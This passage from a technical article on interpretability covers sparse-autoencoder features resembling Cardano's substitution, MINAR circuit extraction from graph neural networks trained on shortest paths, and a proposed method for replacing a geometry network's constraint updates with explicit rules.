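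The agent worked with features from a sparse autoencoder trained on the last hidden layer. It found nine that responded to x plus a fixed multiple of a, regardless of the other coefficient. The median best-fitting multiple was 0.3, close to the 1/3 in the first step of Cardano's method for solving cubic equations. That step replaces x + a/3 with a new variable to remove the squared term. For example, substituting t = x + 2 turns x³ + 6x² into t³ − 12t + 16.

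The resemblance is weak evidence that the network uses Cardano's substitution. The network only had to calculate the polynomial's value, which doesn't require solving an equation. A simpler reason for the quantity to appear is that the curve of every such cubic is symmetric about the point where x = −a/3. When the researcher strengthened or weakened the nine features, the curve stretched vertically, whereas changing the substitution should have moved it sideways. The researcher wasn't sure how to interpret this. The agent helped to find a candidate variable, but nobody produced a program that could replace the network, and one case isn't enough to estimate how often agents succeed.

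### Shortest paths in a graph neural network

He, Jenne and colleagues (2026), in *MINAR*, extracted circuits from GNNs, which are closer to the geometry network. Their first network finds the shortest distance from a starting node to each of the other nodes in a graph. The Bellman-Ford method does this as follows:

1. Give the starting node a distance of 0 and every other node a very large distance.
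2. For each node, add each neighbour's distance to the length of the link from that neighbour, and keep the smallest result if it is lower than the node's current distance.
3. Repeat until nothing changes.

Suppose the links from the start to A and B have lengths 2 and 7, and the link from A to B has length 3. After one round, A has a distance of 2 and B has a distance of 7. In the second round, the route through A gives B a distance of 2 + 3 = 5.

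The network has two layers, enough for two rounds, and is built to take the minimum over neighbours. Training penalised large weights, which pushes unneeded ones to zero. To find the circuit, MINAR compares the network's activations on an ordinary graph with those on a corrupted one, where every link has length zero and the starting node's label is swapped with the others'. It scores the importance of each connection between units with EAP-IG or a similar method, then assembles paths from input to output through the most important connections.

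The researchers tested the circuit by running it alone and by removing it from the network. They also trained a second network on the original task and, at the same time, on predicting whether each node could be reached from the start.

| Network | Part that ran | Distance error | Reachability accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distances only | All 18,240 connections | 0.058 | – |
| Distances only | 10-connection circuit | 0.055 | – |
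| Distances only | Everything except the circuit | 21,871 | – |
| Both tasks | All 18,432 connections | 0.052 | 100% |
| Both tasks | 11-connection circuit | 0.050 | 98.3% |
| Both tasks | Everything except the circuit | 58,038 | 82.0% |

The ten connections match the smallest possible circuit that earlier theoretical work had predicted for this kind of network, so the result is a good check on MINAR, although the case was unusually easy. The network generalised after about 1,000 passes through the training data, but the ten connections didn't work alone until about 3,000. At first, the network used a larger circuit, which the penalty on weights then trimmed. Someone who analysed the network as soon as it generalised would have found a more complicated program.

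The second network's circuit showed that it used its internal value for the distance as a shortcut to decide whether a node was reachable. It multiplied that value by −0.2927, added 2.6463, and treated the node as reachable if the result was positive, which happens when the value is below about 9.04. The usual method, breadth-first search, spreads outward from the start one link at a time and ignores the lengths of the links.

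The shortcut gave 100% accuracy on the test graphs, so the answers did not reveal it. But according to the extracted rule, the network should wrongly treat a node as unreachable if the link connecting it to the start is long enough. Running the full network on graphs with such links would test whether the rule still describes it outside the range of the usual test graphs.

MINAR gave less complete results for a larger GNN trained on seven graph tasks. It found circuits that reproduced much of the network's behaviour, and the circuits for related tasks, such as three that depend on link lengths, shared many connections. But it did not turn these circuits into explicit rules. The network was also unreliable on some tasks, with only 36% accuracy on depth-first search, so a faithful program would have to reproduce many errors.

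### Replacing the geometry network's updates

The geometry network would need a similar extraction for each of its four constraint updates (squares, midpoints, translations and reflections). A researcher would write an explicit rule for each, replace the trained update with it, and leave the rest of the network unchanged. This is a proposal, and Mojžíšek and colleagues do not report trying it.

Translations are a good place to start. The replacement would have three parts:

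1. Read approximate positions for A, B, C and D from their vectors.
2. Calculate where each point should be according to the other three. For D this is B + C − A, and for A it is B + C − D.
3. Write the results into a constraint vector that the network's point update can use.

The first and third parts are difficult. Early on, an unknown point's vector may not represent any position, so the rule needs to ignore it or give it little weight. The point update also adds the vectors from several constraints, so the new vector has to work as one term in that sum. The trained update also has an LSTM memory, which the replacement might need to imitate. MIPS would probably work poorly here, because the network seems to improve its positions gradually and may not have a small set of discrete states.

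The researcher would have to train the mappings that read and write the vectors, and a powerful enough mapping could do the geometry itself. The mappings should therefore be as simple as possible, and the researcher should repeat the test with a deliberately wrong rule, such as D = C − (B−A). If the wrong rule works equally well with its own trained mappings, the success comes from the mappings.

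The rule also has to specify how far the points move in each round. One version could place D exactly as soon as A, B and C are known. Another could move D half of the remaining distance each round, as an optimiser might. With D starting at [9, 9] in the worked puzzle, the first version immediately gives the correct answer, [1, 3]. After three rounds, the second has only reached (2, 3.75), which is nearest to the grid position [2, 4]. If the real network also gives [2, 4] after three rounds, the second version explains the network better, even though [2, 4] is the wrong answer to the puzzle.

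A comparison of the network and its replacement program has to include the network's errors. The trained network fully solves 93.62% of the harder puzzles after 23 rounds, so an exact solver would agree with it on all of those puzzles and pass Huang and colleagues' 90% threshold without reproducing any of its mistakes. Researchers should report separately how often the replacement gives the same wrong position for the same point. The network and the replacement should start from the same random vectors, because these affect which puzzles the network gets wrong.

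The replacement and the network would share some errors even if the rule were wrong, because long chains are hard for many procedures. A second geometry network, trained from a different seed, would provide a baseline. If the replacement predicts the first network's wrong positions no better than the second network does, it may have captured only what makes the puzzles difficult. Replacing one type of constraint at a time would show where a rule fails. For instance, a researcher might find that the translation rule works but reflections need four separate rules for different mirror lines instead of the general formula.
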